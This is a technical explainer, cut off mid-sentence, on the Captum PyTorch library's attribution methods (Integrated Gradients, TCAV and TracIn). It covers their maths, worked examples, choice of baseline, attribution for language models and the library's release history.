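# Integrated Gradients, TCAV and TracIn in Captum: attributing a PyTorch model's predictions to features, concepts and training examples

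## Three attribution questions and the Captum library

Captum is an open-source Python library for interpreting neural networks written in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, released it in 2019 and took its name from the Latin for "comprehension". Most of the library computes attributions, which are scores that assign part of a model's output or error to something that may have caused it. Integrated Gradients scores the features of an input, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) scores concepts that a person defines, and TracIn scores training examples.

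Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra" and someone asks why. They might want to know which pixels in the photograph raised the "zebra" score, whether the classifier's "zebra" score depends on a concept they already have in mind, such as stripes, or which training photographs led the classifier to respond this way.

The answers can differ, and none of them replaces the others. A map of important pixels may highlight the zebra's flank without showing whether the model relied on the stripes, the contrast or the outline of the belly. A test for stripes can help answer that, but it doesn't show where in this photograph the stripes mattered. Neither method shows where the model's reliance on a feature came from. If half of the zebras in the training data stood in the same dry grass, a list of influential training photographs may be the quickest way to notice.

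### A network and its three gradients

A neural network is a function f(x, θ). The input x is a list of numbers; a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. The network applies a series of layers to the input, and the vector of values that a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities that sum to one.

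Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a classifier this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, draws a small batch of training examples, computes their loss and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

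new θ = old θ − learning rate × gradient of the loss with respect to θ

The procedure repeats this step many thousands of times. Engineers usually save a copy of the parameters now and then, and each copy is called a checkpoint.

A gradient lists how fast one number changes as each of several others changes by a tiny amount. PyTorch can compute the gradient of a logit or a loss with respect to any quantity that feeds into it, and the first difference between the three methods is which quantity they use. The toy network in the package description, PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, is small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs, one hidden layer of three units, two output logits and 20 parameters. The hidden layer's output passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

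We can treat the inputs as three pixels and the second logit as the score for "zebra". The input (1, 0, 0) is then one white pixel and two black ones. For this input, the hidden units compute −4, −1 and 2, the ReLU turns these into (0, 0, 2), and the logits are −1 and 5, so the toy network gives "zebra" a probability of 99.75%. The network's gradients are as follows.

- With respect to the **input**, the gradient of the zebra logit is (4, 6, 8). Brightening the third pixel slightly would raise the logit twice as fast as brightening the first.
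- With respect to the **activation**, the gradient of the zebra logit is (0, 1, 2). A slightly larger value in the third hidden unit would raise the logit at a rate of 2.
- With respect to the **parameters**, the gradient has 20 entries, and here the usual starting point is the loss. Suppose that the correct label was the other class. The loss is then about 6.0, and its gradient for the weight that links the third hidden unit to the zebra logit is about 2.0. A training step with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower that weight from 2 to about 1.8.

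Integrated Gradients averages the input gradient along a straight path from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. With an all-black baseline, the two black pixels in the toy example score zero because they match the baseline, even though their gradients are the largest of the three. The scores divide up the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input, whereas a raw gradient measures how the output would respond to a further change in the input.

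TCAV uses the activation gradient. The user collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations from those of other pictures. The classifier's weight vector is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The dot product of the CAV with the activation gradient is positive when moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the dot product is positive.

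TracIn compares the gradients of the loss on a training photograph and on the test photograph, both taken with respect to the model's parameters. At each of several checkpoints, it multiplies the dot product of the two gradients by the learning rate, then adds up the results. A positive total means that training on the first photograph tended to lower the loss on the test photograph.

Integrated Gradients and TCAV explain a fixed network, so they need no earlier checkpoints. They also normally explain a logit, which doesn't require the correct label. TracIn needs both labels and a training history. Captum's *TracInCP Tutorial* offers the method for any PyTorch model with several saved checkpoints, which excludes many downloaded models because they include only the final parameters.

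All three methods are also limited by their use of gradients, which describe the effects of tiny changes. The person who asked about the zebra probably has large changes in mind, such as removing the stripes from the photograph or certain photographs from the training set. Drawing conclusions about large changes from tiny ones takes a further argument or an experiment. Integrated Gradients partly addresses this by using gradients along a whole path, and TracIn by using them across a whole training run, but neither removes the stripes or retrains the model.

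### What goes in and what comes out

| | Integrated Gradients | TCAV | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | Each input feature, such as a pixel in one colour channel | A concept that the user defines | Each training example |
| What the user supplies, besides the model | An input, a target class and a baseline | Examples of the concept, random or contrasting examples, a layer, and a set of inputs from the class | Checkpoints, the labelled training data, a loss function and a labelled test example |
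| What comes back | One signed number per feature; on request, a measure of numerical error | For each concept and layer, the share of inputs with positive sensitivity | One signed number per training example, for ranking those that lowered the test loss and those that raised it |
| What it describes | One prediction | A class, through many of its inputs | The loss on one test example |

Each method depends on something that the user chooses and the network does not determine, and a different choice can give a different answer for the same network and photograph. In *Captum*, the paper describing the library, Facebook engineers Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) warn that the quality of Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline, which the user must choose carefully. For images, they mention black, white and the average of the two as common choices. Each represents the absence of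 features differently, which matters for a photograph of a zebra because its stripes are themselves black and white.

For TCAV, the corresponding choice is the set of example pictures. The calculation uses only the pictures someone labeled "stripes", not the word itself, so if most of them show fabric, the concept will partly represent fabric. For TracIn, the user chooses which checkpoints to include and which layers' gradients to count.

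### Captum from 2019 to 2026

Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum* presented the library as a way for researchers and developers to see which features, neurons and layers contribute to a prediction. It did not mention concepts or training data. Version 0.1.0, released on 9 October 2019 according to the release list on piwheels' *captum* page, included Integrated Gradients, and all its attribution methods relied on gradients or activations. Version 0.2.0, released in March 2020, added methods that need no gradients. They change or hide parts of the input and measure the effect on the output.

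Kokhlikyan and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper that they built Captum because existing libraries of attribution methods supported PyTorch poorly. They sorted attribution into three kinds: from the output to the input features, from the output to the neurons of a hidden layer, and from a single hidden neuron to the input features. They gave all the algorithms one calling convention, so a user can swap one for another with little new code. Much of the engineering went into memory and speed. Integrated Gradients evaluates the network at many points along a path, and Captum splits that work into chunks and can spread it over several graphics processors. In a test with VGG19, an older image classifier, running Integrated Gradients on one photograph with 2,990 points along the path took 41.6 seconds on one processor and 15.1 seconds on eight. The paper mentions concept-based methods only as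 future work.

Captum added TCAV in version 0.4.0, which was released on 7 July 2021, although accounts of the library often date the addition to September, when Meta AI (2021) announced it. The announcement describes one experiment, on a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The engineers defined a concept from positive adjectives and compared it with five sets of neutral terms. In both layers they examined, the adjectives scored clearly higher than every neutral set. The comparison is informative because a concept score on its own has no obvious zero point. However, the experiment used only one tutorial model, and the expected result was known in advance.

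TracIn followed in version 0.5.0, on 3 March 2022, under the name TracInCP (for "checkpoints"). Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists three variants. `TracInCP` uses gradients from all the layers the user specifies. `TracInCPFast` uses only the last fully connected layer, so it needs much less computation. `TracInCPFastRandProj` processes the training set once so that later searches for influential examples take constant time, but it uses more memory. The notes recommend it only for those searches and advise against using it to find mislabelled data.

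Captum's release notes and source code describe the TracIn score in ways that do not quite match. According to the release notes, the score approximates how removing a training example would change the loss. The comments in the source code start from the total amount by which a training example reduces the test loss during training. If the training set holds two near-identical zebra photographs, each may have lowered the test loss a good deal during training, yet removing either one might change little because the other would still be there. The source-code description is closer to what the program computes.

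The three methods are in separate modules. `captum.attr` holds Integrated Gradients and the other methods for features, layers and neurons. `captum.concept` holds TCAV, and `captum.influence` holds the TracIn family. Smaller modules cover evaluation metrics and robustness tests. To use Integrated Gradients, you typically create an object with `IntegratedGradients(model)`, then call its `attribute` method with the input, the baseline and the index of the target class. The TracIn classes have an `influence` method instead.

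Later releases changed the code around these methods more than the methods themselves. Version 0.6.0, released in December 2022, changed the TracIn interface in ways that break older code, so a script from early 2022 will probably need editing. It also fixed a bug that altered the order of concepts in TCAV's output. Anyone who had matched scores to concepts by position could have matched a score to the wrong concept. Version 0.7.0 added tools for attributing a language model's response to parts of its prompt. Version 0.8.0, released in March 2025, added influence functions to `captum.influence`. These also score training examples, but they estimate the effect of giving an example slightly less weight and retraining to the optimum, which requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

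The latest version of Captum listed on piwheels is 0.9.0, dated 17 April 2026. It requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, and PyPI lists its licence as BSD, which permits commercial use. After 0.8.0, the developers retired Captum Insights, a visual interface that had been available since the first release. The project otherwise looks maintained, but releases have slowed, from seven between October 2019 and March 2022 to four in the four years after that. Ecosyste.ms counted 259 open issues and 125 contributors in May 2025. Captum's home page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, has a 2026 copyright line from Meta and no notice of retirement.

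### Why a plausible explanation is not evidence

These tools return an answer for almost any network, good or bad, and the answer often looks right. People tend to accept a map that highlights a zebra's flank because they also recognise zebras by their stripes. But a map can match their expectations without reflecting the network. A simple edge detector, which never uses the network, would also trace the stripes. People can make the same mistake with training examples. Captum's `SimilarityInfluence` ranks training examples by their similarity to the test example, and it would presumably also return zebras for a zebra photograph. So a list of zebras from TracIn is weak evidence that the gradients contributed anything.

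Kokhlikyan and colleagues warned that visual explanations can mislead, and they built two numerical checks into the library. Infidelity perturbs the input and measures the squared difference between the change in output predicted from the attributions and the actual change. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. On six short film reviews, Integrated Gradients had an infidelity of 0.00 every time and a maximum sensitivity between 0.02 and 0.05. Neither score shows that the attributions are correct. The perturbations were small, which keeps both the predicted and the actual change close to zero, so a fairly poor attribution could also have scored 0.00. Attributions that barely change when the input does can also be wrong.

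Researchers have tried several stronger kinds of evidence. They can prove that a score has some property for every network, for example that the scores of all pixels sum to the change in the logit. They can randomise the network's parameters, the training run or the example pictures, and see whether the explanation changes as it should. They can add a known cue to the training data, such as a watermark on every zebra, so that they know what the network relies on before they compute any score. They can delete the pixels or training photographs with the highest scores and measure how much the prediction worsens. They can also give the explanations to people doing a task, such as finding the fault in a broken model, and count how often the explanations help.

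## Integrated Gradients: the calculation and the choice of baseline

The simplest way to score a pixel is to take the gradient of the logit with respect to it, but this fails when the output has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. Once a photograph contains plenty of evidence for "zebra", a small change to any one pixel hardly affects the logit, so the gradient can be close to zero even for pixels that the network depends on.

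Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with a slope of 1 until x reaches 1 and is flat after that. Its gradient at x = 2 is 0, which suggests that x doesn't matter, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises f(x) from 0 to 1.

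Integrated Gradients averages the slope between the baseline and the input, then multiplies it by the change in x. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. From a baseline of 1, the function is flat, so the score is 0. From a baseline of −1, the score is 2. All three scores are correct because they describe different changes, so a score is hard to interpret without its baseline.

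Real classifiers saturate too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually faded photographs in from a baseline image and recorded the output of the image classifier Inception V4. The output for the correct class rose early and then barely changed.

### The formula and its properties

Let F be the output to explain, such as the zebra logit, x the input and x′ the baseline. The straight path between them consists of the points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. The score of feature i is

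IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the path. With a black baseline, the path is a series of copies of the photograph that brighten from black to the original.

Completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in the output, takes three lines to prove. Write g(α) for the output at the point α along the path, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of that slope from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Swapping the sum and the integral gives

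Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof doesn't need F to be smooth everywhere. A ReLU network has kinks, but a kink that the path only crosses doesn't change the integral, because a single point adds nothing to it.

The three-pixel toy network from the previous section shows that scores can satisfy completeness and still depend heavily on the baseline. The zebra logit is 1 for an all-black image and 5 for the input (1, 0, 0). With a black baseline, the scores are (4, 0, 0), which sum to 4. With a white baseline, the logit falls from 19 to 5, and the scores are (0, −6, −8), which sum to −14. Both sets of scores are exact, but the white pixel accounts for the whole change with the black baseline and none of it with the white one.

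Completeness is useful when the size of the output matters, not just the winning class. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network's prediction that a molecule would be active against a biological target. Bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs contributed −3%. These percentages make sense only because the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the molecule and its output at the baseline, and the baseline output was close to zero.

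The same paper proposes several other axioms that attributions should meet. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Completeness implies sensitivity, because the one changed feature must receive the entire difference in output. The raw gradient violates sensitivity at x = 2 in the example above. A related axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on. Integrated Gradients meets this too, because the gradient for such a feature is zero everywhere.

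Implementation invariance requires two networks with the same output for every input to receive the same attributions, however their layers differ. Integrated Gradients uses only the gradients of the overall function, so the layers can't matter. This is harder to achieve than it sounds. DeepLift, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, fails on a pair of tiny networks:

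- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two versions compute the same function. At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLift gives the same attributions for the first version but 2 and −1 for the second.

Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two networks, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the two networks' attributions. Integrated Gradients satisfies this because taking gradients and integrating both preserve weighted sums.

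Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. Symmetry preservation requires symmetric features to receive equal scores when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, with the function x₁ × x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight path raises both features together and gives each a score of 0.5. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0, because changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero, and gives x₂ a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight path preserves symmetry for every function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains more generally that enough axioms together can rule out every method but one.

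Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they didn't trust experiments to show whether attributions are correct. If blanking out the highest-scoring pixels makes the prediction collapse, the scores may have been right, or the network may have reacted badly to a strange image. That is a fair reason to want proofs, but the axioms still leave choices open. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, since x₁ is smaller along the entire path. The Shapley value, an older method from game theory, gives each feature half, because it averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be switched on. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

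### What Captum computes

A typical call looks like this, where 340 is the number of the class "zebra" in the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs:

```python
ig = IntegratedGradients(model)
attributions, delta = ig.attribute(
    photos, baselines=0, target=340,
    n_steps=50, internal_batch_size=40,
    return_convergence_delta=True)
```

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the path, so Captum evaluates it at a limited number of points. It first builds an interpolated copy of the input for each point. It then runs all the copies through the model, computes the gradient of the target output for each, multiplies each gradient by that point's weight and adds up the results. Finally, it multiplies each feature's total by the difference between its input and baseline values.

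Captum uses 50 points by default, according to its *Integrated Gradients* reference page. The user can choose among four kinds of Riemann sum, which use evenly spaced points, but the default method is Gauss–Legendre quadrature. This rule spaces the points unevenly and weights them so that 50 points integrate any polynomial up to degree 99 exactly. It is very accurate for smooth functions, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so some error usually remains.

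If the user supplies no baseline, Captum uses zero for every input value. PyTorch's standard pretrained image classifiers expect normalized images, with the average colour of the training images subtracted, so zero represents that average, a medium grey. Black is about −2 in each colour channel. For these classifiers, it is therefore incorrect to describe a result that uses the default baseline as a comparison with a black image.

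Each point on the path requires one forward and one backward pass through the model, however many features the input has. Fifty steps would take about 0.7 seconds for one photograph at the speed Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured on a single processor. Memory is more often the problem, because Captum by default processes every step for every example in a single batch, so eight photographs at 50 steps become a batch of 400 inputs. Setting `internal_batch_size` to 40 splits these into ten chunks that run one after another, with the same result apart from rounding. The value must be at least the number of examples.

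The output has the same shape as the input, so a colour photograph gets three scores for each pixel, and the user has to combine them to draw a map. Sturmfels and colleagues sum the three channels, take the absolute value and cap the largest 1% of scores so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate the picture. The resulting map is readable, but it no longer shows the signs of the scores.

A positive score means that changing the feature from its baseline value to its actual value raised the target output, on average along the path, and a negative score means that the change lowered it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions had positive scores and their interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network relied on the boundaries. A map of absolute values would have hidden this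 difference by showing the lesions as uniformly bright spots.

A feature can score zero because it made no contribution, because it equals the baseline, like the black pixels in the toy example, or because its positive and negative effects along the path cancel out. The package description on PyPI is therefore too strong when it says that a score of zero means a feature made no contribution.

The `multiply_by_inputs` setting, which is on by default, controls the final multiplication. Switching it off returns the average gradient along the path, which for the toy network with a black baseline is (4, 6, 8) instead of (4, 0, 0). Captum's documentation calls the average gradient a local score and the multiplied version a global score. The average gradient shows how strongly the output responds to each feature along the path, whether or not the feature changed, so the scores no longer satisfy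 completeness. Captum will still return a convergence delta on request, but it won't be meaningful.

### What the convergence delta measures

With exact integration, the scores would sum to F(x) − F(x′). The convergence delta is the difference between the sum of Captum's scores and that total, and Captum returns one delta for each example. A large delta means the calculation needs more steps. There is no fixed threshold for "large", but Sturmfels and colleagues suggest comparing the delta with the size of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

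Two examples in Captum's *Integrated Gradients* tutorial, which use the pair of equivalent networks above, show how much the error can vary. The first network, at the input (3, 1), had a delta of about 0.00001 with the default 50 steps. The second, at (5, 2), had a delta of 0.0057 with 100 steps. The difference comes from the position of the kink, where the gradient jumps. In the first example the kink is exactly halfway along the path, so the points divide evenly around it. In the second it is a third of the way along and falls between two points.

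The delta can also understate the error in individual scores. In the second case the exact scores are 3.3333 and −1.3333, and Captum returned 3.3428 and −1.3371. The first score is off by 0.0095, more than the delta, because the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. With a photograph's 150,528 features, many more errors can cancel.

Even a delta of zero shows only that the integral is accurate, not that the explanation is faithful or useful. Completeness holds for every baseline, so the black and white baselines in the toy example both have a delta of zero, although their attributions differ at every pixel. It also holds for a network that has learned to recognise zebras by the dry grass around them.

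### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, so that the attribution scores add up to roughly the prediction itself rather than its difference from the baseline's output. They also say the baseline should contain no signal of its own. A photograph of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly so that the model's output for "elephant" is zero, but attributions computed from that baseline would partly describe the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions. The researchers preferred black because it tends to give attributions with cleaner edges.

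As in the toy network, though, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, no matter how much the network uses it. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed this in a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal received almost no attribution. Any single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour. For a zebra, a black baseline hides the darkest stripes and a white one hides the lightest. A grey baseline differs from both, but it would hide the grey skin of an elephant.

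The problem also arises outside images. In a medical model, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so zero isn't a neutral way to represent missing information, though it may look like one. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that if a patient really had that reading, integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give it no importance.

They compare several alternatives for images.

- The maximum-distance baseline replaces each colour value with whichever end of the allowed range is further away. No pixel can match it, so nothing disappears. However, the result is a crude negative of the photograph and contains a lot of information about it. The scores then explain why the network prefers the photograph to its negative, which few people want to know.
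- A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail and keeps the broad colours, which comes closer to most people's idea of missing information. But a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring and so scores low. On a zebra this favours the edges of the stripes over their interiors, whether or not the network does.
- Random noise, either uniform or centred on the original pixel values, has no systematic blind spot. In any one noise image, though, some pixels will match the photograph by chance and drop out of the map.

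The natural fix for chance matches is to average the scores over many baselines. Expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Gabriel Erion and co-workers, does this with real training images as the baselines. Instead of computing a full path for each one, it repeatedly draws a random training image x′ and a random α between 0 and 1, then averages

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

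over all the draws. With enough draws, the scores sum to the output for the photograph minus the average output for the training images. The question becomes why this photograph scores higher for "zebra" than a typical one, which is often close to what people have in mind.

Expected gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients with a single baseline to reach the same accuracy, because it averages over baseline images as well as points along the path. Captum offers a version called GradientShap, which also adds a little noise to the input. In the PyPI example, GradientShap used four samples and baselines almost equal to zero, so its results should have been close to those of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. But it returned −0.15 for the first feature, where Integrated Gradients returned −0.59, so four samples were plainly too few.

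Using more samples doesn't fix every problem with expected gradients, which often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). Part of the reason may be that a random training image usually differs from the photograph nearly everywhere, so the gradient at nearly every pixel is multiplied by a large difference.

Sturmfels and colleagues did not identify a single best baseline. They measured how fast the logit fell when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels, but they had to choose what to replace them with, and the blurred baseline did particularly well when the replacement was also a blur. It is sensible to choose the baseline that matches the comparison you want, then repeat the calculation with one or two others. If the zebra's flank scores highly against black, grey and a sample of training photographs, the finding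 doesn't depend on one choice of baseline, but if it scores highly against only one of them, any report of the result should mention that.

### Leaving the straight path

Even with a well-chosen baseline, Integrated Gradients computes gradients at images unlike those the network was trained on. The path from a black image to a photo of a zebra passes through darkened copies of the photo, and the path from a training image passes through blends of the two images. The network's gradients at these points may have little to do with how it responds to real images.

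Saturation makes this worse. If the output rises mostly at small values of α and then levels off, most of the attribution comes from the early part of the path, where the image is darkest and least like a photograph. Integrated Gradients therefore avoids the flat region around the input by relying on gradients from less realistic images. Defenders can correctly reply that the network does compute those outputs, and that any method for removing information has to show it unusual images at some point. This explains why people still use the method despite the objection, but it doesn't make the gradients from near-black images any more relevant.

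One response is to keep both endpoints and change the route between them. For any smooth path γ(α) from baseline to input, the score becomes

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂γᵢ × dγᵢ/dα dα

and the proof of completeness still works. Kapishnikov and colleagues took this approach in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021). The straight path changes all pixels in proportion. Their path depends on the network: at each step it moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first and leaves the influential ones until later. The aim is to avoid the regions where unimportant pixels pick up large, erratic gradients. In an example with a flower pot, the guided path produced fewer scattered scores outside the pot than the straight one.

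A tidier map is weak evidence of a better explanation. Scores outside the object are noise only if the network doesn't use the background, and sometimes it does. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the classifier. Making the path depend on the network also means that attributions are generally no longer linear, because the path for the sum of two networks needn't be the path for either. The path also still passes through unnatural images, such as a half-revealed flower pot.

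Kapishnikov and colleagues describe a variant whose path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one, adding progressively finer detail, which avoids some of the artefacts of fading in from black. Another variant, XRAI, keeps the pixel scores but sums them within regions of the image, so that single extreme pixels matter less. Captum's `IntegratedGradients` always uses a straight-line path, so a user who wants a different path needs separate code.

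### Text and language models

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each labeled with a whole number. There is no sensible path between two labels, because the point halfway between token 500 and token 700 is token 600, which is just another piece of text. The model's first layer looks up each label in a table and replaces it with a vector called an embedding. The lookup has no gradient, but everything after it does, so gradient methods have to start from the embeddings, as *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains.

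Captum's class for this is `LayerIntegratedGradients`. It runs the input and the baseline through the chosen layer and records both sets of activations. It then integrates along the straight line between them, feeding each intermediate set into the rest of the network in place of the layer's real output. For an embedding layer, this produces one score per token per embedding dimension, or 4,096 scores per token in the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 language model. Adding up a token's scores gives a single score for that token, and the total across tokens still satisfies completeness.

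For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero embedding as the baseline, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Captum's default is also zero, but `LayerIntegratedGradients` passes that zero through the lookup table, so the baseline becomes the embedding of the token with ID 0. In GPT-2 that token is an exclamation mark, so the default explanation compares the prompt with a row of exclamation marks. To get a true zero vector, the user can pass embeddings to the model directly and apply the ordinary `IntegratedGradients` class. The path remains a problem with either baseline, because the points between the baseline and the input embeddings usually correspond to no token.

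Explaining a generative model also requires choosing which output to explain. A classifier has one logit per class, while a language model produces a new set of probabilities for every token it writes. For a given response, Captum uses the log probability that the model assigns to it, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

The class `LLMGradientAttribution` wraps `LayerIntegratedGradients` and repeats the calculation for each token of the response. Captum's source code shows that it appends the earlier response tokens to the prompt and explains the log probability of the next one. This produces a table with a row for each response token and a column for each prompt token, and adding up the rows gives the scores for the whole response. The earlier response tokens are the same in the input and the baseline, so they receive no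 credit. For example, if the prompt makes the model write "playing", and "playing" then makes "golf" likely, the prompt gets credit for "playing" in that token's row, but the row for "golf" leaves out the prompt's effect through "playing" because that token is held fixed.

This takes a lot of computation, since a response of 15 tokens at 50 steps each requires 750 gradient evaluations of the language model. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial applies the method to the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and finds that the most important token for the response is "lives". This result might reflect something about the model, or it might come from the default baseline, which for Llama 2 is a row of markers for unknown text. We can't tell which, because the tutorial doesn't use another baseline for comparison.

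Miglani and colleagues focus more on methods that change the prompt and measure the effect. The class `LLMAttribution` supports five of these, including feature ablation, which replaces one part of the prompt at a time, and Shapley values, which replace parts in combination. The user can define a template with slots for a name, city, state, occupation and pronoun, and supply natural alternatives as baselines, such as Seattle for Palm Coast, so that every altered prompt is an ordinary sentence. The user can also group related slots, such as city and state, so that Captum replaces them together and doesn't pair Seattle with Florida.

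Miglani and colleagues used Shapley values and a set of such alternatives to score the response "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Palm Coast had the largest positive score for golf, 1.08, and scored −0.88 for hiking. "Dave" scored 0.47 for golf and −0.45 for cooking, and "His" showed the same pattern more weakly, which they flag as a possible gender bias. These scores are easier to act on than a score for "lives", because anyone can swap the name and check the probabilities directly. However, they come from one prompt and depend on the choice of alternative names and cities.

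The interface has gained options since 2023. The tutorial still describes `LayerIntegratedGradients` as the only gradient method for language models, but the source code now accepts two more, including a layer version of GradientShap. All three work on individual tokens, so templates still work only with the methods that alter the prompt. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, if the user supplies no response, the model generates one of up to 25 tokens and Captum explains that. `LLMAttribution` can also explain the probability instead of its logarithm, and it can process the whole response in one pass instead of token by token, which is faster but may change the logits slightly.

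Saturation can also occur when altering the prompt. The tutorial gives the example of a model that predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. If the prompt describes someone who meets both conditions, replacing only the occupation or only the city changes nothing, so feature ablation gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value calculation also includes replacing both together, which lowers the prediction, so it divides the credit between them.

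## TCAV: from example images to a concept score

Integrated Gradients scores pixels, so it can't directly test whether a network uses a concept such as stripes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed defining the concept with example pictures. Their method, TCAV, needs no retraining and works for concepts that nobody labelled in the training data. It also gives one score for a whole class, so the user doesn't have to look through hundreds of pixel maps for a pattern.

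TCAV assumes that a concept such as "striped" corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, so that moving the activations in that direction makes them more "striped".

### From pictures to a score

1. The user chooses a layer and records its activation for each concept picture, such as striped fabrics and striped walls, and for each picture in a random set.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and labels the picture "striped" if the total is positive. Its weights form the CAV, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side.
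3. For each zebra photograph, the user takes the dot product of the CAV and the activation gradient of the zebra logit. This is the concept sensitivity, and the TCAV score is the share of photographs for which it is positive.

Let v be the CAV, scaled to a length of 1, a(x) the layer's activation for photograph x, and h the function that turns this activation into the zebra logit. The concept sensitivity is

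S(x) = v · ∇h(a(x)) = lim ε→0 [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε

This is the rate at which the logit rises when the activation takes a tiny step towards "striped".

Suppose the layer has only two units, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
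| D | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| E | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The mean of all five is 0.36. The TCAV score measures how often the effect is positive, so the effect's size doesn't change it. If the first four sensitivities were all 0.001, the score would still be 0.8, but the mean would be about −0.04. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size.

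The concept pictures don't have to come from the training data, and you don't need many. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept with an image search engine. "Arms" scored higher than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier finding by other researchers, who had generated an image to get a high "dumbbell" score from the network and found that it showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

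A user can also replace the random pictures with pictures of a competing concept. If separate CAVs for brown hair and black hair are both trained against random pictures, each will partly represent hair in general. Training a classifier to separate brown hair from black hair removes much of what they share. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV and used it in many of their experiments. With three textures, they trained a CAV for each against pictures of the other two combined. A high score for stripes against dots means only that moving from dotted towards striped raises the zebra logit, which might happen mainly because dots lower it.

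### Separating a concept from chance

The classifier produces a CAV for any two sets of pictures, even random ones, and the resulting TCAV score may not be close to 0.5. Because zebra photographs often have similar gradients, a meaningless CAV may have a positive dot product with nearly all of them, giving a score close to 1.

To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random pictures. This gives 500 TCAV scores, which they compare with 0.5 in a t-test:

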